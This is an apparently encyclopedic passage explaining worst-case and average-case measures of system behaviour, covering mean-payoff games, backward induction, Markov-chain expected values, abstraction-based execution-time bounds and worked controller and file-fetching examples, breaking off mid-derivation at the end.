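# Worst-case and average-case measures of a system's behaviour

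## Runs, their values, and two ways to combine them

Worst-case and average-case measures each give a single score to a system that can behave in many ways. A worst-case measure scores the system by its worst possible behaviour, while an average-case measure uses the mean value of all its possible behaviours, weighted by probability. Computer scientists use both to compare algorithms, and engineers use both to compare hardware and software designs. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which should guide a person who must choose without knowing the outcome.

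A system is anything that reacts to inputs, such as a program, a circuit, a web server or a robot. Its environment is whatever supplies the inputs, such as users, nature, other programs or an opponent. A run is one sequence of inputs together with everything the system does in response. A sorting program has short runs, each ending when the list is in order. A server's runs have no natural end, so theorists model them as infinite sequences of events. In a deterministic system, the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, so each input sequence gives exactly one run.

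Formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove properties of programs, traditionally sorts runs into correct and incorrect ones. In *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification*, Henzinger (2013) argued that engineers need finer distinctions, because one correct program may cope with faulty inputs better than another, and incorrect programs may differ in how often or how severely they misbehave. Quantitative verification therefore assigns each run a number, called its value, such as the average delay of a server's answers or the total energy a robot used. Sorting runs into correct and incorrect ones is the special case in which the only values are 1 and 0.

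Most systems have many runs, so assigning a value to each run does not yet give a value for the system. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) separates the question of how to turn the events along one run into a number from the question of how to combine those numbers across runs. The two questions are easy to confuse because "take the worst" and "take the average" are possible answers to both.

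### Scoring a single run

Each step $i$ of a run has a number $v_i$, such as the power the system drew during that step. The simplest score for the run is the largest or smallest of these numbers. This score suits hard limits, such as the current at which a fuse blows, where one bad step matters however good the rest of the run was.

The long-run average, which the literature also calls the limit average or mean payoff, gives every step equal weight:

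$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} v_i$$

The formula uses a lower limit because the running averages of some sequences never converge. If a server is up for 1 step, down for 2, up for 4, down for 8 and so on, its average uptime keeps moving between about one third and two thirds, so the lower limit is one third.

A discounted sum gives later steps geometrically less weight. One picks a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and computes

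$$\sum_{i\ge 0} \lambda^i v_i$$

The two formulas can rank the same runs in opposite orders. Suppose each step has value 1 if a server is up and 0 if it is down. In the first run, the server is up for ten steps and then down forever. In the second, it is down for ten steps and then up forever. The first run has the lower long-run average (0 versus 1) but, with $\lambda = 1/2$, the higher discounted sum (about 1.998 versus 0.002). A discounted sum depends almost entirely on the start of a run, while a long-run average depends only on what happens after any finite number of steps. Henzinger therefore recommends discounting for the time until a system first fails and averaging for the mean time between failures.

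A run's value can depend on how grants are matched to requests, as well as on the formula used to combine the waiting times. Henzinger's lecture slides *The Quest for Average Response Time* give a run in which three requests arrive one tick of the clock apart. After a pause, three grants follow, also one tick apart. If each grant answers the oldest open request, all three requests wait 5 ticks. If each grant answers the newest, the waits are 7, 5 and 3 ticks. The average is 5 under both conventions, but the maximum is 5 under the first and 7 under the second.

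The average response time of a run is the mean of the delays in that run, and computing it involves no probability, just as a student's average mark is simply the mean of that student's marks. *Quantitative Automata under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop, 2016) distinguishes this average from the mean over different runs. The claim that a server's "average response time is 3 ticks" could therefore describe one observed run, a bound on the average delay of every run, or an expected value over many runs.

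### Combining scores across runs

Write $f(r)$ for the value of a run $r$, and $R(S)$ for the set of runs of a system $S$. When higher values are better, the worst-case value of the system is

$$V_{\text{worst}}(S) = \inf_{r \in R(S)} f(r)$$

The infimum, written inf, is the greatest number that no run's value falls below. It replaces the minimum because an infinite set of runs may have no lowest value. For example, a server might stay down for any finite number of steps before it comes up for good. With the discount factor of one half, a run with $n$ steps of downtime scores $2^{1-n}$. These scores get arbitrarily close to 0, so the worst-case value is 0 although no run scores 0. For costs, where lower is better, the worst-case value is the supremum, the least number that no run's cost exceeds.

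The average-case value needs one more ingredient, an input distribution $\mu$, which assigns probabilities to the input sequences the system may meet. If $S(x)$ is the run that a deterministic system produces on input sequence $x$, then

$$V_{\text{avg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[f(S(x))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. For the simplest case, Chatterjee and colleagues take a system with response time $r_0$ on input 0 and $r_1$ on input 1. If input 0 is twice as likely, the average is $(2r_0 + r_1)/3$. The worst-case value is the larger of $r_0$ and $r_1$, whatever the probabilities.

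*Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) puts both formulas in one framework, where the user picks one rule for scoring each run and another for combining the scores. One of its examples is a server whose runs consist of blocks, each a stretch of uptime followed by a strictly shorter stretch of downtime. A run's score is the long-run fraction of time the server is up. Every run scores at least 0.5, since at every point the server has been up longer than it has been down. In one run, the blocks are 1 step up and none down, then 2 up and 1 down, then 3 up and 2 down, and so on. This run scores exactly 0.5, because the one extra step of uptime per block matters less and less as the blocks grow. The worst-case value is therefore 0.5.

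An average-case value for the same server requires probabilities for its runs. Suppose each block is equally likely to be 2 steps up and 1 down or 3 steps up and 1 down. Blocks then average 2.5 steps of uptime out of 3.5, so the average-case value is about 0.71. A different distribution over the same runs can give a different value.

Chatterjee and colleagues remark that taking the worst case comes naturally to people trained in verification, because they consider a program incorrect if even one run violates the specification. In performance evaluation, people usually average across runs instead.

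### Four ways to score a response time

Because the two choices are independent, a designer who cares about response time can choose from at least four measures. In the names below, the first word refers to the combination across runs, and the last word refers to the score along each run.

- *Worst of worst*: the longest delay in any run.
- *Worst of average*: the highest average delay that any run can have.
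- *Average of worst*: the expected value, over runs, of a run's longest delay.
- *Average of average*: the expected value of a run's average delay.

Henzinger's slides give the example of a system that takes one of two branches with equal probability. On one branch, the longest delay is 2 ticks and the average delay is 1.5. On the other, both are 3. The worst of worst and the worst of average are therefore both 3, the average of worst is 2.5, and the average of average is 2.25.

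Four invented servers show how far the measures can pull apart. Delays are in ticks, and lower is better.

| Server | Its runs | Worst of worst | Worst of average | Average of worst | Average of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every delay is 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Delays alternate between 1 and 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 90% of runs: every delay is 2. 10% of runs: every delay is 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
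| D | 90% of runs: delays alternate between 0 and 3. 10% of runs: every delay is 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.35 |

Each server does best on exactly one measure: A on the worst of worst, B on the worst of average, C on the average of worst, and D on the average of average. Users who must never wait more than 4 ticks need server A. B suits a user who submits thousands of requests in one session and wants a bound on the total wait. C and D suit an operator who can accept that one session in ten goes badly throughout, with C the better choice if the operator cares about the longest delay in a session and D if the average delay matters more.

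### When the system itself is random

Many programs toss coins, in the sense that they draw random numbers and act on them. The same input can then lead to different runs, and there are two sources of variation to deal with, the input and the coin tosses. The University of Waterloo's *Definitions*, a page of lecture notes on randomised algorithms, lists three costs for such a program. Let $\text{cost}(c, x)$ be the cost on input $x$ when the coins fall as $c$. One can take the worst over both, or the worst input while averaging over the coins, or the average over both:

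$$\max_{x}\max_{c}\ \text{cost}(c,x), \qquad \max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\text{cost}(c,x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\text{cost}(c,x)\big]$$

The difference between the worst case and the average can be infinite. The notes describe a program that repeatedly tosses a fair coin, does one unit of work each time the coin lands heads, and halts at the first tails. Its expected work is 1 unit, but its worst-case work is unbounded because any number of heads can come before the first tails.

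The middle formula is the usual one for randomised algorithms. In his lecture notes *Randomized Algorithms* (University of Illinois, 2010), Jeff Erickson calls it the worst-case expected running time. He stresses that it assumes nothing about which inputs are likely, because its only probabilities come from the program's own random choices, which the programmer controls. His example is finding the one nut among $n$ that fits a given bolt. Testing the nuts in a fixed order takes $n-1$ tests in the worst case, while testing them in random order takes $(n+1)/2 - 1/n$ tests on average, wherever the right nut is. For 100 nuts, that is 99 tests against an expected 50.49. Randomising can therefore improve a worst-case score, although it also complicates the definition.

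Verification also combines averages with worst cases, using *Markov decision processes*, which model systems where some steps are random and others are open choices. A random step might represent a component that fails at a known rate, and an open choice might represent the action of a user or an unknown environment. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) explains that the worst-case expected reward averages over the random steps and takes the worst result over all ways of making the open choices.

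The result can depend on whether the environment can react to the coin tosses. For example, a program might toss a fair coin and score 1 if the next input differs from the toss and 0 if it matches. If the environment must fix all the inputs beforehand, the expected score is one half whatever the inputs are. If it sees the toss before supplying the input, it can match the toss and hold the score to 0 every time. Erickson's formula fixes the input before the tosses. In a Markov decision process, the usual convention lets each open choice depend on everything that has happened so far.

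The choice also affects what can be computed. Henzinger and colleagues consider random machines with finitely many states that read an endless input fixed in advance. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can compute the worst expected value over all inputs, whether a run's value is its long-run average, its largest number or its smallest number. The question is open for discounted sums. If the inputs instead come from a known finite *Markov chain*, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, the average over both the inputs and the machine's random choices can be computed in polynomial time, even though a worst case is usually expected to be easier to pin down than an average.

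Averaging over random choices does not always lower a run's worst-case score. In another of their examples, a communication channel has a one-in-ten chance of taking a branch with a step that costs 5 each time it sends a message. Every other step costs 1. A run's score is the largest cost that keeps recurring. Over an endless series of messages, the cost of 5 recurs forever with probability 1, so the expected score is 5, the same as if every message took that branch. A long-run average would be between 1 and 5.

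### Two controllers with the same worst case

Chatterjee, Henzinger, Jobstmann and Singh built their 2011 paper around a small example in which a difference that most engineers would care about doesn't show up in the worst case. Two clients share a resource, such as a printer or a block of memory. At each step either client may request it, and a controller grants it to one client at a time. The controller must be fair, meaning that every client that requests the resource eventually gets it, and faster grants are better.

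The first controller alternates between the two clients, starting with client 1, regardless of their requests. The second controller grants the resource to client 2 if only client 2 is requesting it, alternates between the clients if both are requesting it, and otherwise grants it to client 1 by default.

Chatterjee and colleagues give each client 1 point for a step in which it has no unanswered request and 0 for a step in which it is left waiting. The value of a run is client 1's long-run average plus client 2's, so the maximum is 2. Suppose the clients take turns making requests, starting with client 2. The alternating controller is out of phase with the requests and serves each one a step late, so the run has a value of 1. The responsive controller serves every request at once, which gives a value of 2.

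If both clients request the resource at every step, at least one client is always waiting, so no controller can score more than 1 on this input. These two controllers never score below 1 on any input, because each grants the resource to some client at every step, and that client is not waiting. Both controllers therefore have a worst-case value of exactly 1, so the worst case alone gives no reason to prefer either.

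The two controllers differ in their average scores. Suppose the four possibilities at each step (no request, client 1 only, client 2 only, both) each have probability one quarter, independently of earlier steps. The alternating controller then averages 1.5 and the responsive one about 1.67. The worst-case measure does not reflect this gap because it depends only on how bad the worst run is, not on how many runs are that bad. The gap also depends on the assumed inputs: if both clients are certain to request the resource at every step, the two averages fall to 1 as well.

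## The value of the worst run

A system usually has far too many runs to check one at a time, so the standard way to find the worst one is to treat the environment as an opponent trying to make the system do as badly as possible. This doesn't assume that the environment is really hostile. The situations that can arise are the vertices of a graph, and the possible moves are the edges between them. The system chooses the next move at some vertices, and the environment chooses it at the others. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, describe the aim as a strategy for the system that ensures a minimum level of performance against every strategy of the environment.

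### Working backwards through a small game

If every run ends after a few moves, *backward induction* finds the worst-case value. Suppose a program has to fetch a file quickly. It can read a slow disk, which always takes 9 seconds, or contact a nearby server, which takes 1 second and shows whether the server is free. If the server is free, the file arrives 2 seconds later. If it is busy, the program can join its queue, which takes another 3 or 12 seconds, or use a distant server, which takes another 5 or 6 seconds. The environment determines whether the nearby server is busy and how long each wait lasts.

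Backward induction begins with the last choices:

1. In the queue, the environment picks 12 seconds. With the distant server, it picks 6.
2. A program that finds the nearby server busy should therefore use the distant one, which leaves at most 6 seconds to go.
3. Once the program has contacted the nearby server, the environment compares a free server (2 seconds) with a busy one (1 + 6 = 7 seconds) and makes it busy.
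4. At the start, the program compares the disk (9 seconds) with the nearby server (1 + 7 = 8 seconds) and contacts the server.

The worst-case value of the game is 8 seconds. In general, if $c(s,t)$ is the cost of moving from $s$ to $t$, the cost still to come at $s$ is

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \min_t\,[c(s,t) + V(t)] & \text{if the system moves at } s \\ \max_t\,[c(s,t) + V(t)] & \text{if the environment moves at } s \end{cases}$$

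with $V = 0$ where a run ends. The calculation uses each move once, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

No program can guarantee to finish this task in under 8 seconds, but many have a worst case longer than that. For example, a program that always joins the queue when the nearby server is busy can take 1 + 1 + 12 = 14 seconds. Scoring an existing program requires searching only over the environment's choices, since the program's are fixed, but designing a good program requires searching over both.

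Loops in the graph complicate the calculation, because a run might go round one for ever. If every move has a positive weight and the system only has to reach a target, the worst case still takes only polynomial time to compute, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

### Long-run averages

A server that runs forever has no last move to work backwards from. Theorists model its long-run average cost as a *mean-payoff game*. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) defines this as a game on a finite graph where every edge has a cost and every vertex has at least one outgoing edge. Two players build an endless path, each choosing the next edge at their own vertices. One wants a low long-run average cost, and the other wants a high one.

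For example, suppose a server with nothing in memory can either save its next record to disk, which uses 4 units of energy, or hold it in memory, which uses 1. Once the server holds a record, the environment determines whether a user asks for it. A request uses 5 units and empties the memory, while a step without a request uses 2 units and leaves the record in place. If the server always saves to disk, it uses an average of 4 units per step. If it always holds the record, it uses an average of (1 + 5)/2 = 3 units per step when a user asks every time, or 2 when nobody ever asks. The higher of these averages, 3, is still below 4, so the server should hold its records, and the worst-case value is 3.

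This calculation considered only *memoryless* strategies, which make the same choice on every visit to a vertex. This is sufficient because of a theorem that in every mean-payoff game, both players have memoryless strategies that are optimal from every starting vertex, even against an opponent whose choices depend on the entire history. Neither player can do better by randomising. When both play memoryless strategies, the path eventually enters a cycle and repeats it for ever, so the long-run average is the average cost around that cycle.

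The theorem reduces an infinite set of strategies to a finite one, but the finite set can still be enormous. A player with two choices at each of 30 vertices has more than a billion memoryless strategies. Scoring an existing system is much easier. If its strategy is memoryless, the environment's best reply leads to the reachable cycle with the highest average cost, which known algorithms find in polynomial time.

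Those algorithms also make answers about the best possible system easy to check. Suppose someone asks whether any system can keep its average cost at or below some threshold. An optimal strategy for the system proves a yes, because anyone can compute the environment's best reply and check the resulting average. An optimal strategy for the environment proves a no in the same way. The question therefore belongs to two classes of problems, NP (a yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly) and coNP (a no has one), as Zwick and Paterson showed in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* (1996). *Universal Graphs and Mean Payoff Games* (2020) notes that the problem is unlikely to be NP-complete, that is, among the hardest in NP, because that would make NP and coNP the same class.

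Finding the answer is harder than checking it. Zwick and Paterson's algorithm is fast only when the edge weights are small. In March 2026, Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (2026) that nobody knew a deterministic subexponential algorithm. In October, OpenAI released one that runs in quasipolynomial time, as part of a collection of 722 manuscripts that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow's index to the results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), groups it with algorithms for related games, including some with random moves. At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina reached quasipolynomial time by a different and more general method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026).

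A quasipolynomial running time has an exponent that grows with the input size, but only as fast as a power of its logarithm. For an input of size $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Both are impractical numbers of steps, so the advance matters mainly for theory. As of late 2026, nobody had published a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every mean-payoff game. But *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the costs. If the environment's moves are random with known probabilities, polynomial-time algorithms for finding the best long-run average have existed for decades.

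A worst-case guarantee has to hold against every opponent, so tuning a system against one very strong opponent may not avoid this difficulty. Dorfman and Zwick give a two-vertex game in which one player has two optimal strategies, and the other player's best reply to the first does badly against the second.

### Pass/fail verification as a worst-case score

If correct runs have the value 1 and incorrect runs the value 0, proving a program correct means proving that its worst-case value is 1, since a single incorrect run would lower it to 0. The program's average-case value is the probability that a run is correct.

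In *Quantitative Abstraction Refinement*, Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna (2013) calculate these scores from the costs of single steps. For a *safety* property, which forbids certain states, an unsafe state costs 1, every other state costs 0, and the cost of a run is its largest step cost. A run costs 0 exactly when it avoids every unsafe state. A *liveness* property requires something to keep happening, such as a server answering requests. Steps with an answer cost 0, the others cost 1, and the cost of a run is the lower limit of its step costs, which is 0 exactly when answers recur forever. In both cases, the worst-case cost of the system is 0 if all its runs satisfy the property and 1 otherwise.

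*The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) describes *parity games*, in which the only payoffs are 0 and 1, as a standard way to encode a broad class of pass/fail requirements on endless runs. Each vertex has a number, and a player wins if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. Assigning 0 to the vertices where a server answers and 1 to all the others gives the liveness property above.

Numerical scores need not be limited to two values. Černý and colleagues suggest replacing the largest cost in the safety score with a discounted sum, which reflects how early and how often a run is unsafe. For example, a run that is unsafe only at step 1 and a run that is unsafe only at step 5 both cost 1 under the pass/fail score, but with a discount factor of one half, the first costs 0.5 and the second about 0.03.

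### Safe bounds from simplified models

The *worst-case execution time* of a real program, the longest it can take on given hardware, is often impossible to calculate exactly. It depends on details such as which data are in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and there are usually too many combinations of program state and cache contents to search. Analysts therefore use an *abstraction*, a smaller model that merges many states into one and assigns the merged state the longest execution time of any state in it.

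Every run of the real program corresponds to a run of the abstraction that costs at least as much. The abstraction may also have runs that the real program can never perform. Its highest cost is therefore never below the true worst case, but may be well above it. Such a bound is safe but loose. (Timing a sample of real runs has the opposite weakness, since the slowest run may not be in the sample.)

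Černý and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that takes an input `v`. If `v` is 1, the program reads the variable `a` 16 times. If `v` is 2, it reads `b` 8 times, and otherwise it reads `c` 4 times. A read from the cache counts as 1, and a read from main memory counts as 25. The analysis first models a cache that tracks only `v` and the loop counter `i`, and counts every read of any other variable as a read from main memory. The table counts only the reads of `a`, `b` and `c`, for a cache that starts empty.

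| Tracked in the model cache | Reads of `a` | Reads of `b` | Reads of `c` | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` and `v` | 400 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| `i`, `v` and `a` | 40 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| `i`, `v`, `a`, and the entry that `b` and `c` share | 40 | 32 | 28 | 40 |

The first bound, 400, assumes that all 16 reads of `a` go to main memory. On the real machine, only the first does, and the other 15 hit the cache, for a total of 25 + 15 = 40. Tracking `a` removes the impossible run from the model. The reads of `b` then add the most to the bound, so the next refinement tracks the entry for `b`. After that, the real program can perform the model's worst run, so the bound is exact.

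Each refinement starts from the worst run in the model because removing any other run would not change the bound. If memory or time runs out, the process can stop early and the latest bound is still safe.

How much a bound tightens depends on what information the model includes. In another of their examples, a system repeatedly takes four steps costing 1, 10, 4 and 3, then three or four steps costing 1 each. Its worst long-run average is 21/7 = 3. If an analyst merges the first four steps into one state of cost 10, a run of the model can stay there for ever, so the bound is 10. If the analyst adds that the system leaves this state after four steps and then takes at least three steps of cost 1, the bound falls to (4 × 10 + 3 × 1)/7, or about 6.14. Then using the average cost of the first four steps instead of the highest lowers the bound to 3.

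Splitting a merged state can also make a bound worse. In one case, it raises the bound on a long-run average from 9 to about 9.33. Before the split, each high-value stretch in the model lasts exactly 5 steps. After the split, each of the stretch's two parts can last between 1 and 4 steps, and the model no longer fixes their total, so a run of the model can take 8 high-value steps in a row.

For some scores, the simplified model is not safe, because it can underestimate the worst run. Suppose the score is the gap between the highest and lowest resource use in a run. Giving each merged state the highest resource use of the states it combines raises the low points as well as the high ones, which can shrink the gap. Černý and colleagues give an example where the true gap is 3 but the simplified model's gap is 2. The method is safe for scores that never fall when a single step uses more resources.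 Sums, maxima and long-run averages all meet this condition.

### What the guarantee covers

A worst-case bound holds for every run in the model, however unusual the inputs. Deriving it requires no probabilities. Henzinger gave this as the reason for concentrating on the worst case when assessing programs, arguing that probabilistic assumptions are reasonable for the load on a network but much harder to justify for the inputs to an individual piece of software.

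The bound also limits every average. Suppose each run $r$ in a set $R$ has a value $f(r)$ of at least $c$, and let $\mu$ be any probability distribution over $R$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mu}[f(r)] = \sum_{r\in R}\mu(r)\,f(r) \;\ge\; \sum_{r\in R}\mu(r)\,c = c$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. When the distribution is continuous, an integral replaces the sum and the argument is the same. The worst-case value is also the highest floor that holds under all distributions, since a distribution could put all its probability on the worst run, or on runs arbitrarily close to it. For costs, the inequality is reversed. A program that always fetches its file within 8 seconds also takes at most 8 seconds on average, whether the nearby server is busy once a year or every day.

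The worst-case guarantee also covers inputs that a probability model leaves out. Bruyère and colleagues let their models assign probability zero to some of the environment's moves, because a model of everyday conditions can't be expected to include everything a hostile environment might do. A 12-second queue with probability zero doesn't affect the average but still counts towards the worst case.

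### How the permitted inputs change the claim

The guarantee covers only the inputs in the model, and small changes to that set can change both the worst-case value and the best design. The table shows the file-fetching game with different limits on what the environment may do.

| What the environment may do | Best first choice | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | Nearby server | 8 seconds |
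| The nearby server is never busy | Nearby server | 3 seconds |
| The queue takes 3 or 4 seconds | Nearby server | 6 seconds |
| The distant server can also take 20 seconds | Disk | 9 seconds |
| The disk and both servers can fail for ever | All equal | No limit |

Permitting fewer inputs can only improve the worst-case value or leave it unchanged, because it removes runs and adds none. However, each assumption about the inputs becomes part of the claim and can weaken it. For example, "fetches the file within 3 seconds if the nearby server is free" guarantees less than "always fetches the file within 3 seconds". If the assumptions contradict each other, no runs remain, and every program vacuously satisfies every specification.

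The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. If the environment can defeat every program, all programs have the same worst-case value, and the measure cannot distinguish good programs from bad ones. Systems can also tie when the worst input is difficult but does not defeat every system, as the two controllers with a worst-case value of 1 did. Excluding the difficult input can break such a tie. If the two clients never request the resource at the same time, the responsive controller's worst-case value is 2, while the alternating controller's is still 1.

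An assumption can also fail once the system is in use. Suppose 99% of fetches fit the original model and take at most 8 seconds, but 1% meet a network failure that the model left out and take 1,000 seconds. The average can then be as high as 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 17.92 seconds. The proof above does not apply, because runs outside the model have a nonzero probability. Henzinger noted that real programs are rarely correct, partly because they depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down.

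Designers can allow for this by also considering what happens when an assumption fails. Henzinger counted a system as robust if a few violations of its input assumptions cause only a few violations of its requirements. Suppose two programs both contact the nearby server first and finish within 3 seconds if it is free. If it is busy, one program switches to the distant server and finishes within 8 seconds, while the other joins the queue and can take 14.

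## The expected value under an input distribution

Average-case analysis treats the environment as random instead of as the opponent assumed in worst-case analysis. In von Essen and Jobstmann's *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (2011), the environment still plays a game with the system, but its moves are random, with known probabilities.

For runs that end, backward induction still works after one change. At a vertex where the environment moves, a weighted average takes the place of the maximum. If $P(s,t)$ is the probability that the environment moves from $s$ to $t$, the expected cost still to come is

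$$V(s) = \sum_t P(s,t)\,[c(s,t) + V(t)]$$

In the file-fetching game, suppose the nearby server is free 90% of the time. If it is busy, its queue takes 3 seconds with probability 0.9 and 12 seconds with probability 0.1, while the distant server is equally likely to take 5 or 6 seconds. The queue averages 3.9 seconds and the distant server 5.5, so the program with the best average joins the queue. Its expected time is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 3.9) = 3.29 seconds. The program with the best worst case, which uses the distant server instead, averages 3.45 seconds. The first program is slightly faster on average, but its worst case is 14 seconds, compared with 8 for the second.

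If a system has loops, calculating the expected value means solving a set of linear equations. *Quantitative Verification* (Kwiatkowska, 2007) gives the example of a protocol that sends a message successfully with probability 0.98 at each attempt and otherwise tries again. The expected number of attempts $x$ satisfies $x = 1 + 0.02x$, so it is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. As with the coin-tossing program, the worst-case number of attempts has no limit.

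### Long-run averages from a Markov chain

For a system that runs forever, Chatterjee and colleagues compute the expected long-run average in four steps:

1. Describe the inputs by a Markov chain whose states each supply one input.
2. Combine this chain with the system. Each combined state records the state of the input chain, the system's memory, and anything the scoring rule has to remember, such as which client is waiting.
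3. Find $\pi(s)$, the long-run share of time that the combined chain spends in each state $s$.
4. Multiply each share by the expected reward $r(s)$ for a step from that state, and add up the results.

If every state can eventually reach every other, the shares are the only solution of

$$\pi(s) = \sum_t \pi(t)\,P(t,s), \qquad \sum_s \pi(s) = 1$$

and the system's value is $\sum_s \pi(s)\,r(s)$. The first equation is a balance condition: over a long run, the chain enters each state as often as it leaves it.

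Suppose each client in the opening example makes a request with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other client and of earlier steps. The input chain then has no memory, so for both the alternating and the responsive controller, the combined states include only the controller's state and which clients are waiting.

The alternating controller serves each client at every second step. A client scores 1 in a step when the controller serves it. In the step after that, it has no old request open, so it scores 1 unless it makes a new request, which gives an expected score of $1-p$. Each client therefore averages $(1 + 1 - p)/2$, and the two together average

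$$V_{\text{alternating}} = 2 - p$$

The responsive controller takes slightly more work. If nobody is waiting at the start of a step, someone has to wait only if both clients make a request, which has probability $p^2$. If a client is already waiting, the controller serves that client next, and the other client has to wait only if it makes a request in the same step, which has probability $p$. Let $w$ be the share of steps that begin with a client waiting. The chain must enter and leave the waiting states equally often, so

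$$(1-w)\,p^2 = w\,(1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{p^2}{1-p+p^2}$$

The expected rewards are $2 - p^2$ from a step that begins with nobody waiting and $2 - p$ from any other step. Weighting them by their shares gives

$$V_{\text{responsive}} = (1-w)(2-p^2) + w(2-p) = 2 - \frac{p^2}{1-p+p^2}$$

At $p = 1/2$ the two values are 1.5 and 5/3 (about 1.67), which match the paper's. Chatterjee and colleagues keep the two waiting states separate and find long-run shares of 2/3 for the state with nobody waiting and 2/9 and 1/9 for the waiting states. The rewards from these states are 7/4, 3/2 and 3/2, and the weighted sum is again 5/3.

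| Request probability $p$ | Alternating | Responsive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.900 | 1.989 | 0.089 |
| 0.3 | 1.700 | 1.886 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 1.100 | 1.110 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference is $p(1-p)^2/(1-p+p^2)$. It peaks at about 0.19 when $p$ is near 0.36. As $p$ approaches 1, it shrinks in proportion to $(1-p)^2$, because both clients request the resource almost all the time and the responsive controller ends up alternating too.

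The value depends on the order of the requests as well as their frequency. If the clients take turns, each makes a request half the time, just as it does when $p = 1/2$. But the alternating controller then scores 2 or 1 instead of 1.5, depending on whether it is in phase with the requests. An input distribution for a reactive system therefore has to cover whole sequences, not just how often each input occurs.

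For these controllers with independent requests and $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, almost every run has this same long-run average, because the combined chain can get from any of its recurring states to any other. This fails if the chain can get stuck in different parts of the graph. Server C, from the earlier table, has an average delay of 2.8, but each of its runs averages either 2 or 10.

The expected value can also depend on the starting state. Kwiatkowska describes an analysis of how Bluetooth devices discover each other, which used PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models. The model had 17,179,869,184 possible starting states. The expected time until the first reply ranged from 625 microseconds to 2.5716 seconds, depending on the starting state, and 860,160 states, or about one in 20,000, had the longest expected time. Calculating a single average for the protocol would also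 require a probability for each starting state. Without those probabilities, one can still report the worst expected time.

How hard an expected value is to compute depends on how runs are scored. In their work on quantitative automata, Chatterjee and colleagues score a run by computing a total for each task, such as the wait for each request, and then combining the totals. If the score is the long-run average of the totals, its expected value can be computed in polynomial time. If the score is the largest or smallest total, and steps can subtract from a total as well as add to it, no algorithm can compute the expected value exactly in general, but exponential-time algorithms can approximate it.

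### Finding the system with the best average

The problem of designing a system with the best average is a Markov decision process in which the system makes all the choices and the environment's moves follow fixed probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, if the system must also satisfy a safety property, an algorithm can construct the best system in polynomial time.

They tested a tool based on this method on the two-client problem, with request probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. When the only requirement was never to serve both clients at once, the tool built a controller that always puts the same client first and averages 1.854. The paper says this controller favours the busier client, but the number fits the opposite rule. Both clients make a request with probability 0.12. If the quieter one goes first, the busier one waits until a step when the quieter one makes no request, which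 has probability 0.7. The share of steps with someone waiting is then 0.12/(0.12 + 0.7), or about 0.146, and the average is 1.854. Putting the busier client first gives 1.833, because the quieter client then tends to wait longer than the busier one would.

A controller with fixed priorities could leave one client waiting forever if the other made a request at every step. That run has probability zero, so it has no effect on the average. Chatterjee and colleagues also count a requirement as met if it holds with probability 1, so by their definition this controller is fair. Ruling out long waits barely worsens the average here. When they required the controller to answer every request within two steps, the tool built the responsive controller, which has an average of 1.850.

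With a liveness requirement, sometimes only a system with unlimited memory can achieve the best average. Such a system spends longer and longer stretches earning rewards before it returns to meet the requirement. It still meets the requirement infinitely often, but the share of time it spends doing so falls to zero. A system with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to this average.

### What the average guarantees

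An average-case guarantee is a claim about frequencies. If a program makes many independent fetches under the assumed probabilities, its mean time will almost certainly be close to 3.29 seconds. If a system fails with probability one in a million, ten million independent runs will contain about ten failures, and the chance of no failures is less than one in 20,000. A worst-case guarantee against failure would mean that none of the runs fail.

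If the quantity being measured is never negative, its average limits how common very large values can be. When the mean is $m$, the probability of a value of at least $t$ is at most $m/t$, a result called *Markov's inequality*. For example, if the mean fetch time is 3.29 seconds, at most 3.29% of fetches can take 100 seconds or more. The bound holds for every such distribution with that mean, so it is often far from exact. In the file-fetching game, no fetch takes 100 seconds.

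The average may be of little use for judging a single run. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) treats the expected value of a bet as the average over many plays made in parallel, and argues that deciding whether a single bet is worth taking requires further assumptions.

The guarantee also belongs to one distribution: the responsive controller's average falls from 1.67 to 1.11 if $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

### When the inputs change

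A failure rate under one distribution can still limit the failure rate under another, provided that no input has become too much likelier. Let $\mu$ be the old distribution and $\nu$ the new one, and suppose that $\nu(x) \le K\mu(x)$ for every input $x$. If the system fails on a set of inputs $F$, and its old failure rate was $d = \mu(F)$, then

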